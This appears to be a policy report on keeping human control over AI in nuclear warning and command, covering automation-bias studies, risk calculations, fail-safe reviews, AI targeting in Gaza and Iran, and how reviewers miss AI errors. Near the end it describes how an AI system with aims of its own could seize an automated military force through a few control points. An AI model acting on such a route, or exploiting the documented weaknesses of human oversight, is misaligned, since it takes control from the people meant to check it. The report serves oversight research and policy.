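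Missile warning is very different from puzzles and meals, and forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when more depended on the answer but tended to defer more to wrong advice, so an officer who takes an alarm seriously won't necessarily be more skeptical of it.

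*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a more military task to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail, then see a recommendation and can change their answer. Because everyone answers before seeing the recommendation, the experiment does not test whether that order matters.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A military that chose its displays by crew preference could easily pick the wrong ones.

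A crew could avoid most of the delay by splitting the work. One operator would assess the raw data without seeing the program's verdict while another checked the verdict, and they would compare conclusions before reporting. This would require a second trained person on every shift and a way to keep the first operator from overhearing the verdict.

### Two minutes and a 97% warning

Suppose relations with another nuclear power have been tense, and a program reports an attack with 97% confidence. The officer has two minutes. The program gives a reading this strong in 99% of attacks, and gives one falsely about once every nine years, or 3,287 days. It assumes a 1% chance of attack that day, because someone switched it to a crisis setting a week ago. Bayes' theorem gives the score:

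P(attack | reading) = (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 1/3,287) ≈ 0.97

This figure comes from satellite data alone. A radar should have picked up the missiles 30 seconds ago but shows nothing, and the program treats that result as missing data. If a working radar would miss a real attack one time in 20, the lack of a detection should cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 20.

| | Verdict only | Open to challenge |
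|---|---|---|
| Result | Attack, 97% | Attack, 97% |
| Sensors | Not shown | Satellite: strong signal. Radar: nothing, 30 seconds after missiles should have appeared |
| Earlier readings like this | Not shown | Three in 27 years, all false |
| Result if the radar's silence counts | Not shown | 62% |
| Result if the day's starting risk is one in 10,000 | Not shown | 25% |
| Result if both apply | Not shown | 2% |

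With the first display, the officer can only trust the program or distrust it. With the second, the officer can see that the most useful step is to call the radar site. If the radar is down, the lack of a radar detection isn't evidence either way, and the score stays at 97%, provided the crisis setting is right. If the radar is working, the officer can report that the alarm comes from one satellite, that a working radar has detected nothing, and that the program is set to assume a crisis. Senior officers can then judge whether that assumption still holds.

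The line about earlier readings is easy to misread. No attack occurred in those 27 years, so every such reading was bound to be false. The officer can conclude from the line that this pattern can occur without an attack, but not that the current reading is harmless.

The second display does not justify dismissing the alarm either. At 62%, an attack is still more likely than not, and the missiles might be coming from a direction the radar does not cover. The officer's job is to pass on the disagreement, which the first display would have hidden.

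Nobody can study 30 lines in two minutes, so somebody also has to choose which ones the display shows. That choice can influence the officer much as a menu of options influences a president. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop saw a need for more psychological research on how people react to different ways of presenting information, with and without AI.

The experiments also suggest that some officers would look at all this and still report 97%. The display should therefore show the sensor readings first, ask for the officer's view, and only then reveal the score.

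### Protecting and recording dissent

An officer who objects to a warning takes a personal risk, because everyone will know who doubted it if the attack is real. An officer who passes on a false alarm can blame the program. Harold Hering's question about the president ended his training as a missile officer, though he had not challenged a particular order.

A written rule could protect officers who object in good faith and give a reason, even if they turn out to be wrong. Promotion boards might still prefer officers who never cause trouble. The rule could also encourage officers to object to everything, so commanders would need to check each officer's objections in exercises against the correct answers.

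The report that goes up the chain of command should include minority views. If one officer puts the chance of an attack at 90% and another at 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if both were unsure. A president should hear that the two disagree and why, which might take ten seconds. Ploug and Holm mention proposals for AI systems to record expert users' disagreements. Over the years, engineers could use such a record to find which readings repeatedly make crews doubt the program.

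Shanahan proposes that American leaders require, at a minimum, "explicit disclosure of any use of GenAI" in assessments that help develop nuclear options. GenAI, or generative AI, produces new text or images, as chatbots do. With such a label, officers might have questioned the false report about the Chinese ship sooner.

Ploug and Holm propose a similar rule for medicine. Most patients will never want all 13 items, but doctors should always tell them when AI advice contributed to a diagnosis, because patients can't question that advice if they don't know it was used.

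But readers would soon stop noticing a general label such as "prepared with AI" if nearly every assessment carried it. The disclosure should identify which claims came from a program, who checked them, and against what. It also has to stay with a claim when someone summarizes or reformats the document, which is when it is easiest to lose. Shanahan's proposal covers only generative AI, so a program that classifies radar tracks would need a separate rule.

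### What there is no time to challenge

There is little time to challenge a computer's warning while missiles are in the air, but this limits some questions more than others. Shanahan largely accepts this problem, warning that leaders in a crisis might be unable to stop and examine AI's part in the assessments they receive. Still, in two minutes an officer can find out whether a radar is working, whether the sensors agree and whether the program is on the right setting. Senior officers in the conference can ask whether an attack makes political sense.

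The officer can't find out in two minutes whether the training data were realistic, or whether an equally good program would misread the same unfamiliar missile. People have to challenge both during design, testing and exercises. In the example, the officer could notice that the radar was silent, but only a reviewer with more time could have asked why the program ignored that silence and had the program changed.

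Alfrink and colleagues recommend open argument over data and models during development, quality checks after a system enters service, and oversight by outsiders. Nuclear secrecy rules out most outsiders, but a team with security clearances from another agency could provide that oversight if it did not report to the program's managers. Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to begin detailed studies now, including red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

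Advance work covers only the failures somebody anticipated, and an officer may have no time to investigate the rest. A rule could at least bar anyone from reporting high confidence until a person has checked one sensor's own data. The rule would delay the response to a real attack if the lines to the sensor sites were down, and a military that plans to launch within minutes would probably want an exception for that case.

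## Tests that would show whether control is real

A rule that officers must check a sensor's own data before reporting high confidence is useful only if someone tests whether they follow it and whether they notice when the data are wrong. Governments have promised human control without saying how to measure it. Researchers have proposed several tests. Some would measure the safety of the whole system, and others would measure the people and software inside it.

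### A limit on the risk of an accident

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that states agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then commit to a measurable target, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. The target would be the same no matter how much of the work people did.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to require particular safety features without working out how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to quantify the risk of reactor accidents, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The commission explains this style of regulation with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet but who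 may use either a rip cord or an automatic device to open it.

To estimate the risk, engineers draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with one fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan describe a tree that begins with AI inventing threat data. With made-up numbers, and a last step for the leader, it could look like this:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Software reports a threat that does not exist | Once in 10 years |
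| Backup systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 |
| Operators who check the source data miss it | 1 in 20 |
| The leader orders a strike because of it | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying these gives a rate of one accidental strike in 200,000 years, 50 times the limit, before counting any other fault. The designers would have to strengthen the safeguards or take AI out of that job.

To build an event tree, a government must state how often it expects its operators to fail, which a pledge of human control does not require. That figure is also the hardest to get right. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods are limited in dealing with human and organizational factors. If the operators miss half of the invented threats instead of one in 20, the risk rises to one in 20,000 a year. The safeguards may also share a weakness, since data convincing enough to fool the backup systems would probably fool the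 operators too.

Even the limit may be too loose. If all nine nuclear-armed states just met it, the chance of an accidental launch over a century would be about one in 11,000. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that governments may find this risk unacceptable, or may be unable to calculate it with any confidence. They think trying to calculate it would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise to keep humans in the loop guarantees.

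### Red lines, trials and reports

Red lines are easier to check than probabilities. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want states to specify how much human control they require and to set clear limits on the type and extent of AI in nuclear systems. They doubt that compliance with the laws of war, a common red line for military AI, would add much here, because it is hard to imagine a nuclear strike that complied.

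In their later study for the same institute, Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states work out together which attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing. They also call for safety standards and reliability testing. Inspectors will have nothing to check until governments fill in the details. A red line that requires an officer to review every alert also can't show whether the officer reviews them well.

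Trials with real operators could show whether human control is real. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes three kinds of test. Engineers would measure how often an AI model makes things up when given data similar to what it would handle in service. Testers would watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate known attacks on the model to see how it and its operators respond.

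Under the memo, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would carry out the assessments. Strategic Command knows the work best, but it would be judging systems it runs and wants. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that people inside and outside the Defense Department see a need for analyses of nuclear war risk done outside the department, partly to consider more ways a war could start.

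Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing international group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks. The group could discuss further limits. This goes beyond the 2025 UN resolution, which urged states to publish their policies, because governments would have to answer questions about their reports. But the experts would see only what each government chose to disclose.

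In November 2026, alongside its call for cooperative agreements, the Arms Control Association's journal published a second feature on the subject, with the same title as a speech Shanahan gave in September. In the speech, he warned of "epistemic capture", which seems to be his name for AI shaping what commanders believe. He considers it more insidious than automation bias. It would be very hard to test for, because examiners can plant an error only if they know it is an error, and they might have learned about the adversary from the same AI as the staff they are examining.

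### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems that looks for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) includes in its scope the design of the weapons, limits on the president's sole authority, a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and a means of destroying a missile after a mistaken launch.

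The United States held a fail-safe review in the early 1990s. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, to chair the review committee, which approved more than 50 steps in 1992. Congress did not order another review until its defense act for fiscal 2022. According to *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the new review was to cover the weapons, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the systems for warning and attack assessment. Its aims included preventing nuclear use after a false warning, so it covered earlier stages of the decision than most of the national pledges do.

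The review's mandate and purpose are public. Bell (2024), then a State Department official, told diplomats in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* that the findings would guide American investment and policy. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but it gives no findings, so it is unclear what the reviewers concluded about AI or what the Pentagon changed as a result. The Kirkpatrick committee's final report is now online, so an unclassified version of the newer report may be possible too.

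In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of these reviews. It argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to the decision, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. Three decades passed between the two American reviews, but a developer can retrain a model in weeks. It would therefore make sense to repeat the relevant part of a review whenever engineers replace or retrain a program that feeds into warnings or options.

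Besides testing the computers, reviewers would have to consider how an adversary could manipulate the people who use them. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, warns that an adversary could use commercial data to identify people with nuclear duties, then deceive or threaten them with messages tailored to each person. The targets might be the only people who knew the messages existed. A warning officer who had spent a week reading convincing fake news about an imminent attack would interpret an alarm differently, even if all the software worked perfectly.

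The proposals complement each other fairly well, since each would miss something that another might find:

| Proposal | What it measures | Who would check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident limit | Estimated risk of an accidental launch | Each government, by an agreed method | Faults nobody put in the tree, and poor guesses about people |
| Red lines | Whether a banned use or connection exists | Depends on the agreement | Whether the people left in place exercise judgment |
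| Risk assessment framework | Made-up outputs, automation bias, resistance to attack | Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office | Unknown attacks, and weaknesses its own staff overlook |
| Fail-safe review | Weaknesses across the whole nuclear system | An independent committee | Changes made after the review |
| Regular reports | What a government says it does | A standing group of experts from many states | Anything the government leaves out |

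### Four measurements from an exercise

None of these proposals includes scoring criteria, but the federation's operator trials and ordinary practice in human-factors research suggest four things examiners could measure.

In the most direct test, examiners plant an error in an exercise, such as an outdated sensor reading or a wrong estimate of deaths, and record how often staff catch it before the leader decides. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. Doing this on a live warning computer would be reckless, as the training tape of 1979 showed, so the military would need a separate system with identical displays. Staff would know that it was an exercise and probably look harder than usual, which would inflate their scores.

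Examiners could also measure how much time the leader has left after the staff finish their checks. They should look at the slow runs as well as the average, because the phone line to a radar site is likely to be busy in a crisis. If staff skip checks to save time, the examiners should use the time the full set would have taken.

How often people change the software's recommendations is harder to interpret, because teams with the same rate can differ in judgment. Suppose two teams each review 100 recommendations, 20 of them flawed, and each team changes 20. The first changes 16 flawed recommendations and four sound ones, so it is exercising judgment. The second changes four flawed and 16 sound ones, which is one in five of each kind and no better than choosing at random. A useful score needs examiners who know beforehand which recommendations are flawed.

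Finally, examiners could have the leader ask for something that is not among the prepared options, such as a smaller strike, a message to the other government, or an order that both names a successor and delays any response until the first impact. They would then record whether the staff could prepare it in time. If the staff can't, the leader is limited to the prepared options, as Borger nearly was in the simulation.

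### Scoring an imagined system

Suppose a country tests a system in which software combines the sensor data, assesses the attack and recommends a strike. It runs 40 exercises, and in each the leader has 12 minutes from the first alert to order a launch. Twenty of the exercises contain a planted error that makes the recommended strike unsound. In ten, the leader asks for an option that is not on the menu. The pass marks and results in this example are invented, but a country running such a test would have to set its own pass marks before the exercises began.

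| Measurement | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person gives or withholds the order | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | Pass |
| Staff catch the planted error before the leader decides | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Fail |
| Time left for the leader after a full check | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | Fail |
| Someone changes the recommendation | At least 15 of 20 flawed, at most 4 of 20 sound | 2 of 20 flawed, 2 of 20 sound | Fail |
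| Staff prepare an unlisted option in time | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Fail |

The staff missed 17 of the 20 errors and caught one of the other three too late to change the recommendation. They were as likely to change a sound recommendation as a flawed one. The government could still truthfully announce that a human had made the decision in every exercise.

These results could also replace the guess in the event tree. If operators miss 17 of every 20 errors instead of one, the estimated risk of an accidental strike rises from one in 200,000 a year to about one in 12,000.

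A prepared order to wait and a display that shows the sensor readings first would be simple fixes for some of these failures. The shortage of time is harder to fix. If a full check takes nine of the 12 minutes, the country needs faster checks, or forces that don't depend on a decision within 12 minutes.

Failing one of these tests should count for more than passing it. Twenty planted errors are enough to show that this system is bad but too few to show that another is good, because a crew that misses one error in seven would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. Commanders might also train their crews on the kinds of error that came up last year, so outside examiners would have to keep inventing new ones. Shanahan points out that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient".

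### What one state can show another

A country's own reviewers can at least check that the software in service is the software they tested. They can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the program in service. A foreign inspector would need access to the warning computer to do the same, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that. Even a matching fingerprint would not reveal a changed alert threshold if engineers stored the threshold in a separate file.

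Saltini and Pan agree that states have no simple way to verify a pledge of human control, and they think bans on particular uses of AI would also be extremely hard to verify. Their own accident limit has a similar problem, because a rival would have to trust the numbers in the event tree, and a government could choose favorable ones to meet the limit.

Declarations are the easiest step but prove the least. A government could list the functions in which it uses AI, say where an officer must review the output, and name the office responsible for testing. A rival could not confirm any of this, but it could ask about gaps and compare the declaration with later budgets, speeches and leaks. A false declaration would also require the government's own officials to keep quiet about it.

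Bell recounts that in 2023 the United States proposed several steps to the other four nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, including crisis communication channels, notice of missile launches, openness about nuclear policy and budgets, and keeping a human in the loop for nuclear command. By July 2024 the five had reached no consensus on moving forward. Launch notices would have been especially useful, because other countries can check each notice against what their own sensors detect. A warning officer who knew a rival had announced a test for that morning would also have good reason to question an alarm.

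Exchanges of practice require less of governments, since each state can keep its results private. NTI and its partner organizations have held workshops on fail-safe reviews with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. Participants could compare how they plant errors, how they test tired operators, or what leads them to repeat a review. They would learn whether other states have thought seriously about the problem, but not how well those states' crews perform.

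Observed exercises could show more. Two countries could invite each other's officers to watch a warning crew respond to a simulated attack by a fictional enemy. The simulation would include an error that the visitors had chosen from an agreed list. The visitors could see whether the crew had access to separate sensor readings, how long it took to check them, and whether an objection reached the person playing the leader. They could not tell whether the country's real warning center worked the same way, because the host could build a model control room and staff it with its best people. But a successful exercise would prove that the host knew how to do the job properly, and a failure in front of visitors would be hard to explain away.

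Fail-safe reviews, like firebreaks, avoid the verification problem because a country can adopt them for its own benefit, and Andreasen stresses that they need no treaty. If China found and fixed a fault in its warning software, Americans would be safer even if they never heard about it. But a secret review does nothing to calm a rival who suspects the worst.

### Would detailed limits help an enemy?

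Governments have a serious objection to publishing any of this. If a country announces that it will never report high confidence without a radar detection, an enemy knows to jam the radars first. If the country says its leader needs five minutes, the enemy can look for an attack that leaves four. Test results could be even more useful to an attacker. A rival who learned that a crew had missed 17 of 20 errors would know that false data had a good chance of going unnoticed.

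One reply is that governments can publish how they test without publishing the settings or the scores. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which introduces a research project on possible agreements, points out that AI largely comes from private companies. Its standards and testing practices are therefore already partly public, and easier to refer to in an agreement than a secret military program. For example, two governments could promise to test operators under fatigue by a published method, while each keeps its results secret.

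Perry World House also thinks that people exaggerate how much of an obstacle the speed of AI development is. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to military capabilities that are still taking shape years later. That seems right for large command systems, but it is less convincing for the analyst with a chatbot whose report sent aircraft toward a Chinese ship, because that didn't require redesigning a command system.

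An attacker also gains almost nothing from knowing about some limits, for example that a country's warning software has no connection to its launch system, or that an officer may record a dissenting view. Both facts help reassure an enemy that isn't planning to attack, because they give it less reason to fear retaliation for an attack that never happened.

The objection still holds for a rule that depends on a particular sensor or a fixed number of minutes. Governments have good reason to keep those details secret, but they could show them to legislators and reviewers with security clearances. American officials set a precedent when they briefed Congress on their review. A foreign government would have to take the word of those who saw the details, and it would have little reason to if they worked for the command that ran the system.

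## What launch authority shows about human oversight of advanced AI

Governments would probably keep the results of tests on warning crews secret, but researchers have published tests of people who approve a machine's work in more ordinary settings. Programmers accept code that AI agents write, and officials sign decisions that software recommends. A nuclear launch is an extreme case of the same arrangement.

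### How well people check a machine's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run it and question the agent. They fixed the error in only 28 of these 71 tasks. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

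Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The success rate on hidden errors then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase. Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had involved a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but the result is worrying for anyone overseeing a machine that is right for months at a time.

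In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. If an AI with reviewers like these were wrong 5% of the time, then in 1,000 outputs they would catch 22 of the 50 errors and object to 95 correct outputs. About four in five objections would be mistaken, so a manager could easily learn to ignore them.

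People can also do much better with AI than without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of court cases in which the defendant had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant that gave citations were more accurate than unaided reviewers and 24% to 34% faster, depending on the legal requirement they were checking. They had a list of specific requirements and could compare the AI's answers with the documents, whereas a programmer looking for an unknown error has to work out what to check.

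*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) fits both results, arguing that oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them and the available interventions are effective. However, most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

### Rules that assume people can do it

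*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software and found that people generally cannot do what the policies ask. As a result, the policies make faulty software seem safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Four years later, human review was still becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

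Green would require an agency to justify using the software and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. The court study suggests some agencies could pass this test, but a nuclear command could hold only a secret version of the review.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what overseers need. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The participants in the programming study had most of these abilities and still missed 61% of the hidden errors. A provider could therefore formally meet the requirements without anyone knowing how many mistakes its users catch.

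Article 14 also contains a civilian version of the two-person rule. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can seriously harm the person identified. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes from the whole Act, so the Act would not cover software built only for missile warning.

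When oversight fails, the overseer often takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology at their own expense. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on readings that wrongly suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

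Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had left out the indicator and the managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters. In a nuclear false alarm, the warning officer would be in a similar position to those operators. A president is different, because a president can order changes to the warning system long before a crisis.

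### Who sets the clock

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced shortages of time. In missile warning, the shortage is inherent because the missile's flight time sets the limit. Their example of an induced shortage is Israel's reported use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, where the pressure came from commanders and the number of targets.

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people to kill (Fortune, 2024). One source said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp," normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). A source for an earlier +972 investigation compared the work to a factory and said officers were "judged according to how many targets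 we manage to generate."

According to Ynetnews, +972's sources said the military approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was 90% accurate. If officers checked only whether a target was male, they could not have detected when Lavender had marked the wrong man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes these reports. It told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and military operatives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF as calling Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

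The accounts conflict on what Lavender is, but both could be partly right about how targets were checked. Commanders may have ordered a full examination of every target while some officers spent 20 seconds on each. That figure comes from one anonymous source and may not be typical. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence suggests the military favored speed over accuracy, but says outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Records of how long officers took and how many targets they rejected would settle much of the dispute.

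*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, gives a simple condition for when real review is possible:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time a proper review of each one takes, and *C* is the total time reviewers have. Suppose a system marks 30,000 people and a proper review of each takes half an hour. Reviewing them all would take 15,000 hours, or 30 days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. If their commander wants the list in a week, the analysts have seven minutes to review each person. If they spent 20 seconds on each, they would finish in under four hours.

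A commander can fix this kind of shortage by adding analysts, extending the deadline or shortening the list. During a missile alert, extra officers would not delay the missile's arrival, but a government still partly controls the time available for a decision through its plans to launch under attack.

The American military has also used AI to select targets quickly. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the military struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, with the help of Palantir's Maven system. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams were presumably working at once and may have prepared some targets earlier. One of the targets was a school in Minab. The strike on the school, which the senators want investigated, killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Palantir then changed Maven to review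 its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The change may catch outdated data like those reportedly used for Minab, but it does not give officers more time.

Missile warning officers could also face more alerts than they can properly assess. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Petrov had only one alarm to consider. With a modern decision-support system, he might have faced dozens of high-confidence alerts at once, each needing a response.

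### An army with one decision-maker

Most of these problems concern people who check too little. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Torges (2026) considers what happens when militaries replace those people. Officers and soldiers mostly obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. This makes it hard to get a whole army to carry out a bad order.

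Automation removes that protection gradually. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft, replacing human pilots who could have hesitated. Another machine could coordinate the drones, and another could coordinate several such groups, until one person at the top commands a force with no other humans who could object. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or an AI system with aims of its own could then seize the force by compromising very few points of control.

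Torges would borrow three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command:

- Integrity of command: the force acts only on genuine orders, which codes and hardened communications help to guarantee.
- Containment: no single commander or system can reach too much of the force, and the parts do not all share one weakness.
- Soundness of command: someone checks the order itself, either because more than one party must agree or because those further down can refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

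Containment depends on avoiding a shared weakness. Suppose a hacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one command system. If one system runs the whole force, the chance of losing all of it is 1%. If five systems each run a fifth, and their failures are unrelated, the chance of losing three or more is about one in 100,000. But if all five use the same software, one flaw could let a hacker take over all of them, and the risk could return to about 1%.

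American nuclear practice helps much more with integrity than with soundness, since nobody else has to agree to a launch the president orders. Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits it. The history of American launch authority supports him on this, but it counts against his opening claim that no single mistake or illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's militaries, since a president could order retaliation in response to a false alarm.

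Refusing orders on legal grounds should work better against a coup than against a false alarm, because an order to arrest the legislature is unlawful on its face.

Safeguards borrowed from nuclear launch would also be more of a burden in an ordinary army, because drones that patrol a border have to work every day, while nuclear weapons can stay locked for decades. A commander who needed a second person's approval for each mission would soon want an exception.

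### Where the comparison breaks down

Launch decisions are rarer than most approvals of AI work, and mistakes in them are harder to correct. Approving military target lists has something in common with both.

| | Launch after a missile warning | Strikes from a target list | Code from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people approve one | Never so far | As many as 1,000 in a day | Many times a day |
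| What sets the pace | Missile flight and launch plans | Commanders and the length of the list | Deadlines and habit |
| Can people undo a mistake? | No | No, but they can change the procedure for later strikes | Usually |
| How they learn about mistakes | Exercises and past false alarms | Investigations, often late or incomplete | Tests and users' complaints |

How well reviewers catch errors is much easier to measure when they approve things often. A company could plant 200 errors in its reviewers' ordinary work over a few months. If they caught 44%, the company would know their true catch rate to within about seven percentage points. A nuclear command that planted 20 errors in exercises would know its rate only to within about 22 points. The company could also tell reviewers their scores, and such feedback may be part of why the programmers improved.

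But the company's reviewers have a harder time staying alert. On a calm day, a warning officer has good reason to think an alarm is false. Someone who checks a good AI agent has good reason to think its work is correct, so approving it without looking is nearly always the right answer. Rules for ordinary oversight therefore have to deal with boredom rather than the panic a president faces.

The rule that every check must come before the decision also suits a launch better than it suits most office work. If a company can reverse a mistake within a day, it may do better by letting the AI proceed and inspecting a sample of its work afterwards. Requiring approval for everything could leave reviewers with only 20 seconds for each of thousands of harmless changes.

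Some approvals of AI work resemble a launch order because their effects may be impossible to reverse. Nobody can recall copies of a model once a company has published it for download, and a bank may never recover a large payment to a thief. An organization could identify such actions in advance, reserve its reviewers' time for them and require two people to judge the evidence separately. A president may have to decide quickly because a rival that expects hesitation may strike first. An organization would seldom face that pressure, since a company that takes another day to check a release usually loses only money or customers.

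The nuclear promise is also hard to copy because it depends on there being one decision that matters most. An AI agent might make 5,000 small changes to a company's software in a month, none of them comparable to a launch order. A manager who approves only the finished product is like a president choosing among strike plans that only software has examined. Saying that "a human decides" means little for such an agent until the company specifies which changes a person has to understand.
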